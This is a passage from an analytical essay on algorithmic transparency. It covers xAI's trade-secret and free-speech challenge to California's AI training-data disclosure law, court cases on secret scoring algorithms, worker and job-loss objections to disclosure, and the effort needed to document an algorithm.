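The law exempts certain systems for security, aircraft and national defence, but it has no exemption for trade secrets. It also does not specify how long or detailed a summary must be, and it sets no penalties of its own. The state would probably enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and was too vague to obey. The next day it posted a brief disclosure that, by its own account, revealed no secrets. It then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it until the case was over.

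In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claimed that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. As an example, it said that most developers might collect court decisions from the courts' own websites, but one that also used a less obvious source, such as the legal site Justia, might train a better legal model. If that developer had to name the source, competitors could collect the same material. xAI also listed its precautions, which included confidentiality agreements, access limited by role and time, and simulated security breaches.

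A competitor could plausibly gain in the way the example describes. A bank cannot easily obtain a rival's repayment records, but a developer that learns where a rival found its data may be able to download or license the same data. The name of a source can therefore be more useful to a competitor than a description of the algorithm. This does not apply to data that only one company has, such as its own users' conversations, or to sources that every developer already uses.

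On 4 March 2026 the federal judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction. He accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), but faulted xAI for making its claims too general. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets but argued that the differences matter. However, xAI did not allege that any of its own datasets were unique or unusually large or small, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Courts in that part of the United States require a party to describe its secret precisely enough to distinguish it from common knowledge in the field.

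A firm can try to meet this requirement without making its secret public, because courts can receive evidence confidentially. xAI's motion cited orders in other lawsuits that protected AI training data from disclosure. The company could have offered to show the judge one dataset that no competitor had. It is unclear from the ruling why it did not. Perhaps it had none that it was willing to describe even in confidence, or perhaps its lawyers thought a general claim would be enough so early in the case. xAI can still present better evidence later.

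OpenAI and Anthropic had published summaries of their training data by January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary groups the data into broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The article adds that OpenAI began collecting data around 2018. A competitor could have guessed nearly all of this. xAI's disclosure also names only broad groups.

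Hattingh concludes that it would be highly unusual for information this general to be a trade secret. A developer with a new way of filtering data, for instance, can state that it filters its data without explaining how. The published summaries do not prove that the law is harmless, because California might later decide that they are too thin and demand more. But xAI would then be objecting to the more detailed demand, and it would still have to identify the secret that complying would expose.

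### When a disclosure law takes property

If xAI identifies a trade secret, it must still show that the law amounts to a taking. Its boldest claim is a *per se* taking, meaning that the government has seized the property outright or wiped out its value. In that case a court does not weigh the public benefit. xAI reasons that the owner of a secret has essentially one right, to keep others out, and that publication ends that right.

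The closest precedent is *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a 2002 decision about a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose what was in their products. Musser calls it the only case in which a court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One considered publication a total loss of the property. The other thought the total-loss rule should apply only to land, but voted to strike down the law after weighing the circumstances.

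That weighing uses three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City*, a 1978 Supreme Court case. A court considers how much the regulation harms the owner economically, whether it upsets expectations the owner reasonably relied on when investing, and the character of the government's action, including its public purpose. Judge Bernal's decision was based on xAI's failure to identify a secret, so another court may still have to weigh these factors. The table compares xAI's arguments with those available to California, most of which Hattingh set out before the ruling.

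| *Penn Central* factor | For xAI | For California |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | Competitors could find the same sources and copy xAI's models | A general summary reveals little, and competitors have published theirs |
| Expectations when investing | xAI began work in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill, and both state and federal law protected trade secrets | States have long required product disclosures, and no tradition protects summaries of AI training data |
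| Character of the action | The law mainly benefits competitors, and companies cannot mark anything as confidential | The state is regulating its own market so that the public can judge the products |

The economic harm factor favours California until xAI names something it would lose. xAI has a better case on expectations. California can say that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, and that companies that dislike it can stay away. But Hattingh admits that this argument is much weaker for models released before the law existed, because their developers can no longer choose to stay out.

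A 2025 decision about drug prices may help California here. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld an Oregon law that made drug companies disclose information about their prices. It held that companies in a "highly regulated" industry could not reasonably expect their secrets to stay secret. xAI urged the US Supreme Court to hear the drug makers' appeal in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), and warned that the same reasoning could expose its training data or the formula for Coca-Cola. However, generative AI was hardly highly regulated in early 2023, so xAI can argue that its position was different.

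The character of the law is the least settled of the three factors. *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance* (Swift, 2026) reports that xAI draws a comparison with the Coca-Cola formula, while the law's supporters liken the summary to an ingredient label. Both comparisons assume an answer to the disputed question of how much detail the state can demand. Drinks companies print their ingredients on the can and still keep their formulas secret. Hattingh argues that the public has an interest in the data, for example because collection dates help users spot outdated answers, but concedes that disclosure to a regulator could meet part of that interest.

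A successful takings claim would also not give firms an absolute right to withhold information, because the Takings Clause lets the government take property if it pays for it. In *Monsanto*, pesticide makers had to submit data to a federal agency, which could use it to approve competitors' products. The Supreme Court accepted a system in which a dissatisfied company first went to arbitration over the value of its data. Musser suggests that AI laws should include a similar procedure, which would make it harder for a court to strike down a whole statute. AB 2013 has no such procedure. Legislators can also avoid the question by exempting trade secrets, as Hattingh notes that SB 53, California's law on catastrophic AI risks, explicitly does.

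### The claim that needs no secret

xAI came closest to success with its argument about free speech. The First Amendment protects a company's choice to say nothing as well as its choice to speak, and courts usually examine laws that compel speech very strictly. They are more lenient about commercial speech, which includes product information for potential customers. Judge Bernal found that AB 2013 probably belongs in that category, because people can use the information to choose between AI models.

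The state therefore had to show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and is not more extensive than necessary. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of this part of the ruling. xAI argued, as others have, that the summaries were useless to consumers. The judge replied that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim once both sides had produced evidence, for instance that the summaries do little to help consumers decide. An injunction requires a likelihood of success, which is a higher standard.

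The speech claim does not depend on having a trade secret. A company could win it even if every competitor already knew where its data came from, because the question is whether the government may compel the statement. If a court strikes down AB 2013 on this ground, the ruling will not show whether disclosure helps competitors.

The vagueness claim did worse. xAI argued that it could not tell whether a summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages, and that the law defines neither "dataset" nor "data point". Bernal pointed out that the company used "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty, and that the law lists what a summary must contain. The objection about length is fair, but it weakens the takings claim, because nobody can be sure the law requires disclosing a trade secret until it is clear how much detail the law requires.

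The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. xAI had argued in writing that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what data to collect. California answered that the company had still not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. According to Popular AI, the court had published no decision by 28 November. The court is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief. Meanwhile, the law remains in force and the case in the lower court is on hold.

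### A refused phone contract in Austria

AB 2013 is unusual because it requires companies to disclose information to the public, including competitors. By contrast, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025, concerned a request from a single customer.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how the assessment worked. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not complied, but the authority enforcing that ruling decided that the company had done enough, although it had given CK nothing more. A court in Vienna then asked the Court of Justice what the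 law required.

The Court held that the company must explain, briefly and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, because the customer could not be expected to understand it. The Court suggested that a company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, CK might learn that the same application would have passed with a longer payment history.

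The algorithm's recipe is the easiest part to defend as a trade secret, and it is also the part that helps an ordinary customer least. The customer's right to an explanation and the company's interest in secrecy therefore conflict less than they seem to.

If an explanation may still contain a trade secret, the Court requires the company to give the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also ruled that the outcome must depend on the individual case, so a national rule like the one in Austria's data protection act cannot generally deny access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

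The judgment gives authorities little guidance on how to strike that balance, and one authority may favour companies far more than another. But a company can no longer settle the matter just by claiming a trade secret, because someone outside the company will check the claim.

### Teachers in Houston and a defendant in Wisconsin

In two American cases, a public body had used a private company's secret algorithm to help make a decision. The people affected had no comparable right to an explanation, so they relied on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure when the government takes away someone's liberty or property.

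The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with EVAAS, which used pupils' test results to estimate how much each teacher contributed to their progress. The district aimed to remove most of the teachers with poor ratings. The software company SAS, which produced the scores, treated its equations and source code as trade secrets and did not reveal them even to the district. The teachers' union sued.

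In *Houston Federation of Teachers* (2017), federal judge Stephen Smith allowed the union's claim about unfair procedure to go to trial, though he rejected other parts of its case. The district admitted that the scores could contain mistakes, and it did not correct them promptly because correcting one teacher's score could change those of others. Smith concluded that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right.

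The judge did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if a public agency makes important employment decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify. SAS therefore kept its secret, but the district lost one of the uses that made the product valuable.

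The Wisconsin Supreme Court had been more willing to allow secrecy the year before, in *State v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. When the judge sentenced him to six years in prison, he referred to Loomis's high risk score from COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, would not disclose how the tool weighed its factors. Loomis argued that this made it impossible to check whether the sentence was based on accurate information.

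The court upheld the sentence. Loomis had seen the scores and could check the answers that went into them, such as those about past offences. The sentencing judge had also given other reasons for the sentence and said it would have been the same without COMPAS. For future cases, the court ruled that a score may not determine the sentence and that reports containing a score must carry written warnings. One of the warnings is that the developer has used its proprietary rights to prevent disclosure of how the tool works.

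The court's argument about checking the inputs is the weakest part of its reasoning. Even if every answer on the questionnaire is correct, the formula can give one of them far too much weight, and a defendant who sees only the answers and the score cannot detect this. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

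### Who had to prove what

| Case | What had to be proved or produced | Who would see the secret |
|---|---|---|
| *xAI v. Bonta* | xAI had to identify actual trade secrets that the law would expose | Everyone, if a summary had to contain one |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | The company must produce the information that it calls secret | An authority or court, and the customer only as far as it decides |
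| *Houston Federation of Teachers* | The teachers had to show that they had no meaningful way to check their scores | Neither the teachers nor the district |
| *State v. Loomis* | The defendant had to show that the sentence rested on inaccurate information | Neither the defendant nor the court |

Neither the Houston teachers nor Loomis could inspect the formula used to score them. In Houston, the teachers' inability to check their scores was itself the evidence of unfairness, whereas Loomis had to show that the information was wrong, and secrecy removed the best means of showing it. The scores also carried different weight, since the district wanted to dismiss teachers largely because of theirs, while the sentencing judge in Wisconsin treated Loomis's as one consideration among several. Even so, a rule that requires people to prove an error in a formula they are not allowed to see will protect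 bad formulas as well as good ones.

Disclosure would have given competitors little in three of the four cases. Loomis needed an expert to examine COMPAS, and a court could have ordered that expert to keep the details confidential, as courts routinely do when companies sue each other over trade secrets. Northpointe's interest in keeping its formula from competitors justified limiting who saw it, but not withholding it from everyone. Only AB 2013 requires publication, and only of a summary, which is the kind of information least likely to be a trade secret.

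## Fear for jobs as a reason for silence

A firm can often keep its secrets from competitors by showing its algorithm only to a judge or an auditor. That does not help if the firm is worried about its own staff, who work alongside the algorithm and in some countries have a legal right to be told about it.

The workshop card that read "It's taking our jobs!" could express three different claims:

- Staff who learn what a tool does may become anxious or resist it.
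- Experts whom the firm asks to explain their work may fear making themselves replaceable.
- Managers may fear a backlash from the public or unions if they admit that software replaced people.

Each claim is about different information. Staff may worry about what a tool can do, and experts may worry about what the firm will do with their knowledge. A backlash would follow news of how many people had lost their jobs. A news site could publish its comment filter's error rates without mentioning its plans for the moderators' knowledge or any past dismissals.

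### Would telling staff harm the firm?

The worry about anxious staff is a good reason for secrecy only if four premises hold:

- The disclosure would reveal a threat to jobs.
- Staff would not otherwise know about the threat or suspect it.
- Their anxiety would harm the firm.
- This harm would outweigh their interest in knowing.

Whether a disclosure reveals a threat to jobs depends on the tool and on how much the firm says about it. A comment filter that blocks obvious spam and passes every doubtful case to a moderator threatens few jobs, while one that decides every case threatens most of them. If a site announces only that it uses a filter, staff cannot tell which kind it is and may imagine the worse one. Details such as the error rate would help them judge. Moderators can see why the site still needs them if the filter wrongly blocks one legitimate comment in ten, but they have good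 reason to worry if it wrongly blocks only one in 10,000.

Many workers worry about job losses even before an organisation discloses how its algorithms work. UNLEASH (2023), a human resources news site, reports that three in five finance and manufacturing workers feared AI would cause job losses over the next decade. The figure comes from a survey that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, conducted in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

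People can worry about AI in general without knowing about a particular tool, so a firm can often hide a tool even though it cannot stop them from suspecting that it has one. *Social dialogue and collective bargaining in the age of artificial intelligence* (Cazes, 2023) cites a 2019 survey by the German union ver.di, in which a third of the bodies that represent employees in German workplaces did not know whether their employer used AI. Almost two-thirds had no part in planning AI projects. AI can also arrive in an update to software that staff already use, so the employer may not treat it as a new technology that requires consultation.

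Staff may also draw conclusions from silence, as buyers do in Grossman and Milgrom's argument. An employer whose tool threatens no jobs has a reason to say so, and once several employers have, staff elsewhere may take silence as bad news. The argument applies less well to staff than to buyers, because a firm can prove an error rate but can't easily prove that it won't cut jobs next year, so some staff will disbelieve even an honest reassurance.

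Judging whether disclosure harms the firm requires separating the effect of disclosing a tool from the effect of using it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of moderators worry about their jobs at a site without a filter. At a similar site that installs one without telling them, 45% worry, because they notice that fewer comments reach them. At a third site that installs the same filter and explains it, 50% worry. The filter accounts for 25 points of the increase and the explanation for five, but a comparison of only the first and third sites would attribute all 30 to transparency. The explanation might equally have reduced worry.

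A good test would take one firm and one tool, choose at random which staff were told about it, and measure their anxiety, work and resignations. Very little evidence of this kind has been published. A field experiment at the fashion company Tapestry varied how much staff could see of an algorithm's workings, but it tested whether they followed its recommendations, not whether they feared for their jobs. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence how much harm disclosure does, or even whether it usually does any.

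Whether the last premise holds depends on whose interests count. Staff who hear about a threat early can retrain, look for another job or bargain over how the firm uses the tool. Some of what the firm would count as harm consists of staff taking these steps. If a moderator leaves for a safer job, the site has to pay to hire a replacement, but the moderator may be much better off.

Some employers may keep algorithms secret to control staff as well as to spare them anxiety, and workers have no reason to accept control as an excuse. In *Introducing a Multi-Stakeholder Perspective on Opacity, Transparency and Strategies to Reduce Opacity*, the psychologists Langer and König examine algorithms that employers use to hire, schedule and evaluate people. Among the reasons for deliberately keeping these algorithms opaque, they list the wish to know more than the workers do and so keep control over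 them.

Legislators have already rejected anxiety as a reason for silence in the case of mass layoffs. Many employers in New York must give staff 90 days' notice of one. The notice alarms people, and some of them presumably work less well afterwards, but it also gives them three months to prepare, which is the purpose of the law.

### What happens when employers consult

Most available comparisons concern consultation, in which workers hear about a technology and can respond to it. The OECD's 2022 survey covered 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance, in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Cazes, workers who used AI were 9 percentage points more likely to report that it had made their work safer or healthier if their company consulted staff or their representatives about new technology. They were also more likely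 to report that AI had improved their performance. Consultation was typically about twice as common in Germany and the United Kingdom as in the United States.

These figures are weak evidence against the idea that talking to staff about AI generally turns them against it. Companies that consult may be better employers in other ways, or may have tools that give staff little cause for concern. Cazes adds that being consulted might make workers feel better about AI even where little has changed. That would weaken a claim that consultation leads to better technology, but it matters less here, because the objection is that staff who know more will feel worse.

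Another weakness of the comparison is that it covers only people who were using AI at work, so it leaves out anyone who had already lost a job to it. The researchers also asked about consultation on new technology in general, which could mean anything from a single meeting to months of negotiation.

Cazes also analysed a 2019 survey of 45,420 workplaces in 33 European countries. Use of certain technologies was associated with less heavy lifting, and the reduction was 3 percentage points larger in workplaces with a works council (an elected body that represents employees) and 4 points larger in those with a health and safety representative or committee. But the analysis counted robots and smart watches as AI, and less heavy lifting would do little to reassure a comment moderator worried about their job.

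A manager might still fear that informed workers would block a useful tool. The studies of automation that Cazes reviews are mixed. In Germany, workplaces with works councils adopted less automation overall, but the councils seemed to encourage it where many employees did physically demanding work. A study across Europe found that workplaces with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and data analysis. Both findings are correlations, and the technology may have influenced representation rather than the reverse. Still, they are consistent with representatives welcoming some technologies and resisting others, depending on what each meant for staff.

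*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment with workers at three German manufacturers. The experiment simulated algorithmic management, meaning software that assigns, monitors or evaluates work. The researchers could alter the simulation to change both the firm's productivity and the quality of the jobs. In consultations, workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design that, in their judgement, kept the productivity gains and improved the jobs.

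The experiment shows that staff who learn how a system works can help improve it rather than just resist it. But German firms have long experience of works councils, and the participants were designing a simulation with no jobs at stake. Milanez calls for further research with more participants, sectors and countries. The OECD did repeat its own survey in 2026, with over 22,000 workers and 8,000 employers in 13 countries.

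### Experts who keep their know-how to themselves

Firms that build algorithms often depend on the people whose work the algorithms will imitate. The news site's moderators, for instance, might have to explain why one rude comment breaks the rules and another does not. They have a reason to explain this badly if they expect the filter to replace them.

Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, tested whether professionals would share their expertise as readily with AI as with people. They recruited 61 college-educated professionals through an online platform, all working full-time in management, sales, human resources or marketing. Each participant handled a simulated problem from their own field. A salesperson, for example, negotiated with a customer who wanted a bigger discount than the salesperson could approve. The participants wrote down their reasoning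 and discussed the case with two simulated colleagues. A language model then summarised the reusable know-how from all this, and participants could correct the summary.

Finally, the participants decided whether their organisation could store the material for others to reuse. The researchers had randomly assigned them to one of two groups. In the group where human professionals would use the material, 30 of 31 participants (96.8%) agreed, compared with 23 of 30 (76.7%) in the group where AI systems would use it.

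The difference of 20 percentage points comes from seven refusals in the AI group and one in the other. It is statistically significant (p = 0.026), but one more agreement in the AI group would have raised the p-value to about 0.053, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.02 to 0.96, so the true effect could be very large or barely noticeable. Participants' explanations do fit the objection. Those sharing with people wrote more about helping others, while those sharing with AI wrote more about replacement and loss of control.

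Even so, more than three-quarters agreed to let AI use their expertise. They had less at stake than they would at work, since the task was simulated and paid $10. When the researchers offered to add the material to a real repository, the pattern was broadly the same.

A related experiment, *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), comes closer to testing the effect of disclosure itself, and not only of the technology, because it varied what workers knew. In this large online survey experiment, full-time workers in the United States who were told that data about their work could train AI to copy their expertise held some of it back to protect their careers. The draft is labelled "preliminary & incomplete", and survey answers may not match what people do in front of their boss.

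This is the best evidence for the jobs objection. If a firm is open about using its employees' records to train AI, the records it gets may be less useful. The loss could be considerable, because workers say they hold a lot of valuable unwritten knowledge, according to a summary of the paper by D3, a research institute at Harvard. Workers' reluctance to share what they know could also make it harder to document an algorithm accurately.

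Fear for jobs is still a poor argument for silence. The firm would be getting its employees' expertise by withholding the one fact that would make them reconsider, and they would be right to feel deceived if they found out. They may find out anyway. Song and colleagues mention that Meta faced a backlash from employees over its plan to collect data on their work activity to train AI.

A firm could instead give experts a better reason to share. In Song and colleagues' study, participants in the AI group expected that keeping control of their material and getting credit for it would make them more willing to share, and they expected a larger effect than the human group did. Cullen and colleagues found that workers' preferred policy was for each worker to own the data about their own work. In the economists' model, this stops workers from withholding knowledge, but each person's data strengthens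 the firm's bargaining position with everyone else. That could leave all workers worse off, as Cullen and Li (2025) explain in a summary of the draft.

In a hypothetical example, two technicians each earn an extra $20 a day because only they can diagnose a faulty machine. Either technician's records would be enough to train an AI to do this, and both would then lose the extra pay. The firm offers $22 a day for one set of records and will pick a seller at random if both accept.

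| | If the colleague refuses | If the colleague accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A technician who accepts | Gets $22 | Gets $11 on average |
| A technician who refuses | Keeps $20 | Gets nothing |

Each technician does better by accepting, whatever the other does. But if both accept, each can expect only $11, whereas each would have kept $20 if both had refused. If the technicians owned the records jointly, they could refuse any offer below $40. Unions might therefore prefer to negotiate over such data collectively, even though individual ownership sounds more generous.

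There is not yet evidence from a real workplace, but *Creating AI Coworkers*, by Cullen and Perez-Truglia, describes a trial at a large consulting firm that began in July 2026 and should run until July 2027. Employees can train AI agents on their own knowledge, and a randomly chosen half receive recognition, visibility and promotion opportunities for doing so. The firm also randomly varies whether it combines similar agents. The trial should help show how far credit can overcome people's reluctance to share what they know, though consultants who expect a promotion may have less to fear than most workers.

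### Admitting that software replaced people

New York offers an unusual test of whether managers will say that automation cost people their jobs. Since March 2025, employers that file a mass-layoff notice with the state have had to answer whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, explain that the form has a mandatory checkbox, and that an employer who ticks it must then say which technology was involved. (WARN stands for Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification.)

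More than 160 companies filed layoff notices in a little over a year, and none of them blamed AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. Only larger layoffs require a notice. SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act* explains that employers with at least 50 full-time staff must file if they plan to dismiss 25 of them who make up at least a third of the full-time staff at one site, or 250 in total. An employer that dismisses ten moderators, or doesn't replace them when they leave, need not file.

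Outside New York's form, companies have blamed AI for many layoffs. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026. The bank counted only layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI, so the figure excludes hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave.

The total averages about 5,000 layoffs a month. Goldman estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is an average of gross layoffs over three and a half years and the second is an estimate of the net effect at a particular time. But much of AI's effect on jobs may well come from firms not hiring people, which layoff notices don't show.

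Managers may have left the checkboxes empty because they fear a backlash. In Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025), Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a company that sells software to human resources departments, spoke of "real reputational risk" in blaming a layoff on AI. But if that fear were widespread, companies would probably not have announced so many AI layoffs elsewhere.

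The difference may have more to do with what each statement commits a company to. An executive can tell investors that AI allows the company to operate with fewer people, without naming a tool or any task it took over. The New York form is an official document, and an employer who ticks the box has to name the technology. A careful lawyer would probably advise leaving the box empty unless the link between the technology and the layoffs was obvious. Or automation may really have played little part in those 160 companies' layoffs.

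Many job cuts that companies attribute to AI do not involve software doing anyone's job. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts announced job cuts, said in April 2026 that the money for those roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the workers. Lichtenberg puts companies' worldwide AI investment for 2026 at more than $1 trillion. A company that dismisses 500 people to pay for data centres can blame AI in a press release and still truthfully leave New York's box empty.

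Companies can also have a reason to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. Investors may worry if a company says it is cutting jobs because sales are falling, but they may be impressed if it says AI has made those jobs unnecessary. Over half of the American technology companies in the Russell 3000 share index that reported third-quarter results in 2026 mentioned AI and labour together when discussing those results with investors. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, warns against taking such explanations for layoffs at face value, because evidence that generative AI makes workplaces more productive remains scarce.

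Employers' stated reasons for job cuts appear to be an unreliable guide to AI's effect on employment. Challenger counted 38,579 cuts that employers attributed to AI in May 2026, a record and about 40% of that month's total. In October it counted 1,265, a fall of 97%. AI did not become less capable over those months, and Goldman's figures show its use by American businesses still rising. A few very large layoffs could account for the record, but companies may also have found that other explanations suited them better. Market and economic conditions have since overtaken AI as the most cited reason for cuts in 2026.

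Both explanations may be true of the same layoff. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports Goldman's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. An employer may install a tool in a good year, keep everyone on, and dismiss people when orders fall two years later. A yes-or-no question can't capture that well, so New York would learn more by asking which tasks the dismissed employees did and who, or what, does them now.

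Fear of a backlash over job losses is a fairly narrow objection to algorithmic transparency. It may explain why a firm won't say how many people a tool replaced, but not why it withholds the tool's error rates or the source of its training data. Firms can't easily hide dismissals from the workers who lose their jobs, so silence mainly keeps the reason from the public and lets each firm give whichever reason it prefers.

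### What the law makes employers tell workers

Several laws already require employers to tell workers or their representatives about algorithms, even if the information worries them. The table includes New York's question for comparison, although employers there give their answer to the state.

| Rule | Who receives the information | What the employer must reveal | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through apps, and their representatives | How automated systems monitor them and make decisions about them | EU countries had to pass national laws by 2 December 2026 |
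| EU AI Act, Article 26(7) | Affected workers and their representatives | That the employer will use a high-risk AI system on them | Originally due on 2 August 2026; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 |
| Spain's 2021 rule | Works councils | The parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions, hiring or job retention | In force since 2021 |
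| New York's layoff form | The state labour department | Whether technology contributed to a mass layoff, and which | In use since March 2025 |

The Platform Work Directive covers the roughly 43 million people in the EU who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Besides the right to information, it gives them the right to have a human review important automated decisions and to contest them, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing their systems.

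Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that all but four countries missed the deadline to turn the directive into national law, and that unions fear some countries will use the occasion to weaken existing protections. The four that met it were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into law. Germany and Denmark had not even published drafts by 1 December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*.

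Simet and Bacciarelli, who work for Human Rights Watch, give examples of what workers could gain from knowing more. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders who had missed work by reducing their access to shifts, even if they had been ill or on strike. In a survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. Riders who see only that the good shifts have disappeared may not know that missed shifts lower their rating, which they would need to know to challenge the rule.

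Spain's rule goes further in one respect, because it applies to employers in every sector. It also addresses the worry about competitors, since Spanish law requires works council members to keep confidential what the employer tells them in confidence. Article 26(7) of the AI Act applies across the EU but requires less. Employers must say that they will use a high-risk system, a category that includes software for hiring, promoting, dismissing or monitoring people, but Article 26(7) does not require them to explain how the system works.

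The duties in Spanish law, the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive concern algorithms that make or support decisions about workers. They would not normally require the news site to tell its moderators about the comment filter, because it assesses readers' comments, not the moderators. A 2002 EU directive is more relevant to the fear on the workshop card. It gives employees' representatives in larger workplaces a right to information and consultation on decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. Introducing a filter that took over most of the moderators' tasks would probably count as such a decision, but introducing one that took over a tenth might not.

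Employers object that such duties are vague and add paperwork. One critic of New York's question, quoted by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, complained that the proposal gave no guidance on how to present the information or how the state would use it, and called it "one more content obligation" on top of many others. The complaint about guidance is fair, because ticking a box takes little work but deciding whether automation "contributed" to a layoff can be difficult.

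Cazes notes that employers that buy their systems may not have the information to give. They can partly avoid this problem by asking for the information before they sign the contract. Unions want a say at that stage too. The European Trade Union Institute, for example, calls for workers and unions to take part in designing and introducing algorithms, because a system is harder to change once the employer has bought and installed it.

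Some employers' organisations are open to discussing AI with workers. The Confederation of British Industry, for example, has proposed joint commissions of employers and staff. When the OECD questioned 14 union confederations and six employers' organisations in 2022, the employers' main concern was finding new skills, while the unions worried most about ethical problems such as surveillance and discrimination. Since job losses were not the unions' chief concern, employers may be wrong to expect every conversation about algorithms to turn into a dispute over jobs. However, the sample was small and consisted mostly of organisations already active on AI. The OECD also asked before ChatGPT appeared, and unions may rank their concerns differently now.

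Unions are short of people who understand the technology, so a works council that receives 50 pages of parameters may be no better informed than before. Spain's rule helps only where a council member, or an expert the council can consult, can understand the parameters.

Managers often need the same information. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, reported in early 2025, 90% of American firms used algorithmic management tools, as did an average of 79% in the European countries surveyed. TUAC, which represents unions at the OECD, called these rates alarming in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025). According to the OECD, the managers' most common concern was unclear accountability when an algorithm made a wrong decision, followed by their inability to follow its logic. A manager who has to explain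 a rating to an employee needs to know how the software arrived at it, so an explanation that an employer obtains for its staff also helps their managers.

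## The extra work of documenting an algorithm

The claim on the workshop card that read "It's more work..." is hard to dispute, since someone has to prepare every disclosure. But as an objection to transparency, it is weaker if the firm would have done most of the work anyway, and it fails if preparing the disclosure saves more work than it takes.

### The tasks

Most of the work goes into documentation, the written records of how a firm built, tested and used an algorithm. To document its comment filter properly, the news site from the workshop would have to do roughly these tasks.

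| Task | How often | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the algorithms in use | Once, then whenever the site adds or drops one | The site, which can't maintain software it has forgotten about |
| Tracing the training data | Once for each dataset | Mostly the site, which needs to know this to retrain the filter |
| Testing | Before launch and after each significant change | The site, though outsiders may ask for extra tests, such as error rates by group |
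| Writing | One full version, then revisions | Engineers need technical notes, while readers need a plain account |
| Legal review | Before each publication | Mainly the site's lawyers, because of the disclosure |
| Updating | After each change | Engineers and outsiders |
| Answering questions | For as long as the filter is in use | Mostly outsiders |

Updating the documentation can take more time than writing the first version. If a site retrains its filter every month and an editor spends five hours revising the public description each time, the revisions take 60 hours a year. They may take almost no time if a script recalculates the error rates and inserts them into the page.

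Documenting an algorithm also takes more work if it starts late. When the European Commission consulted companies about regulating AI, they said they could no longer recreate many of the datasets behind systems already in use.

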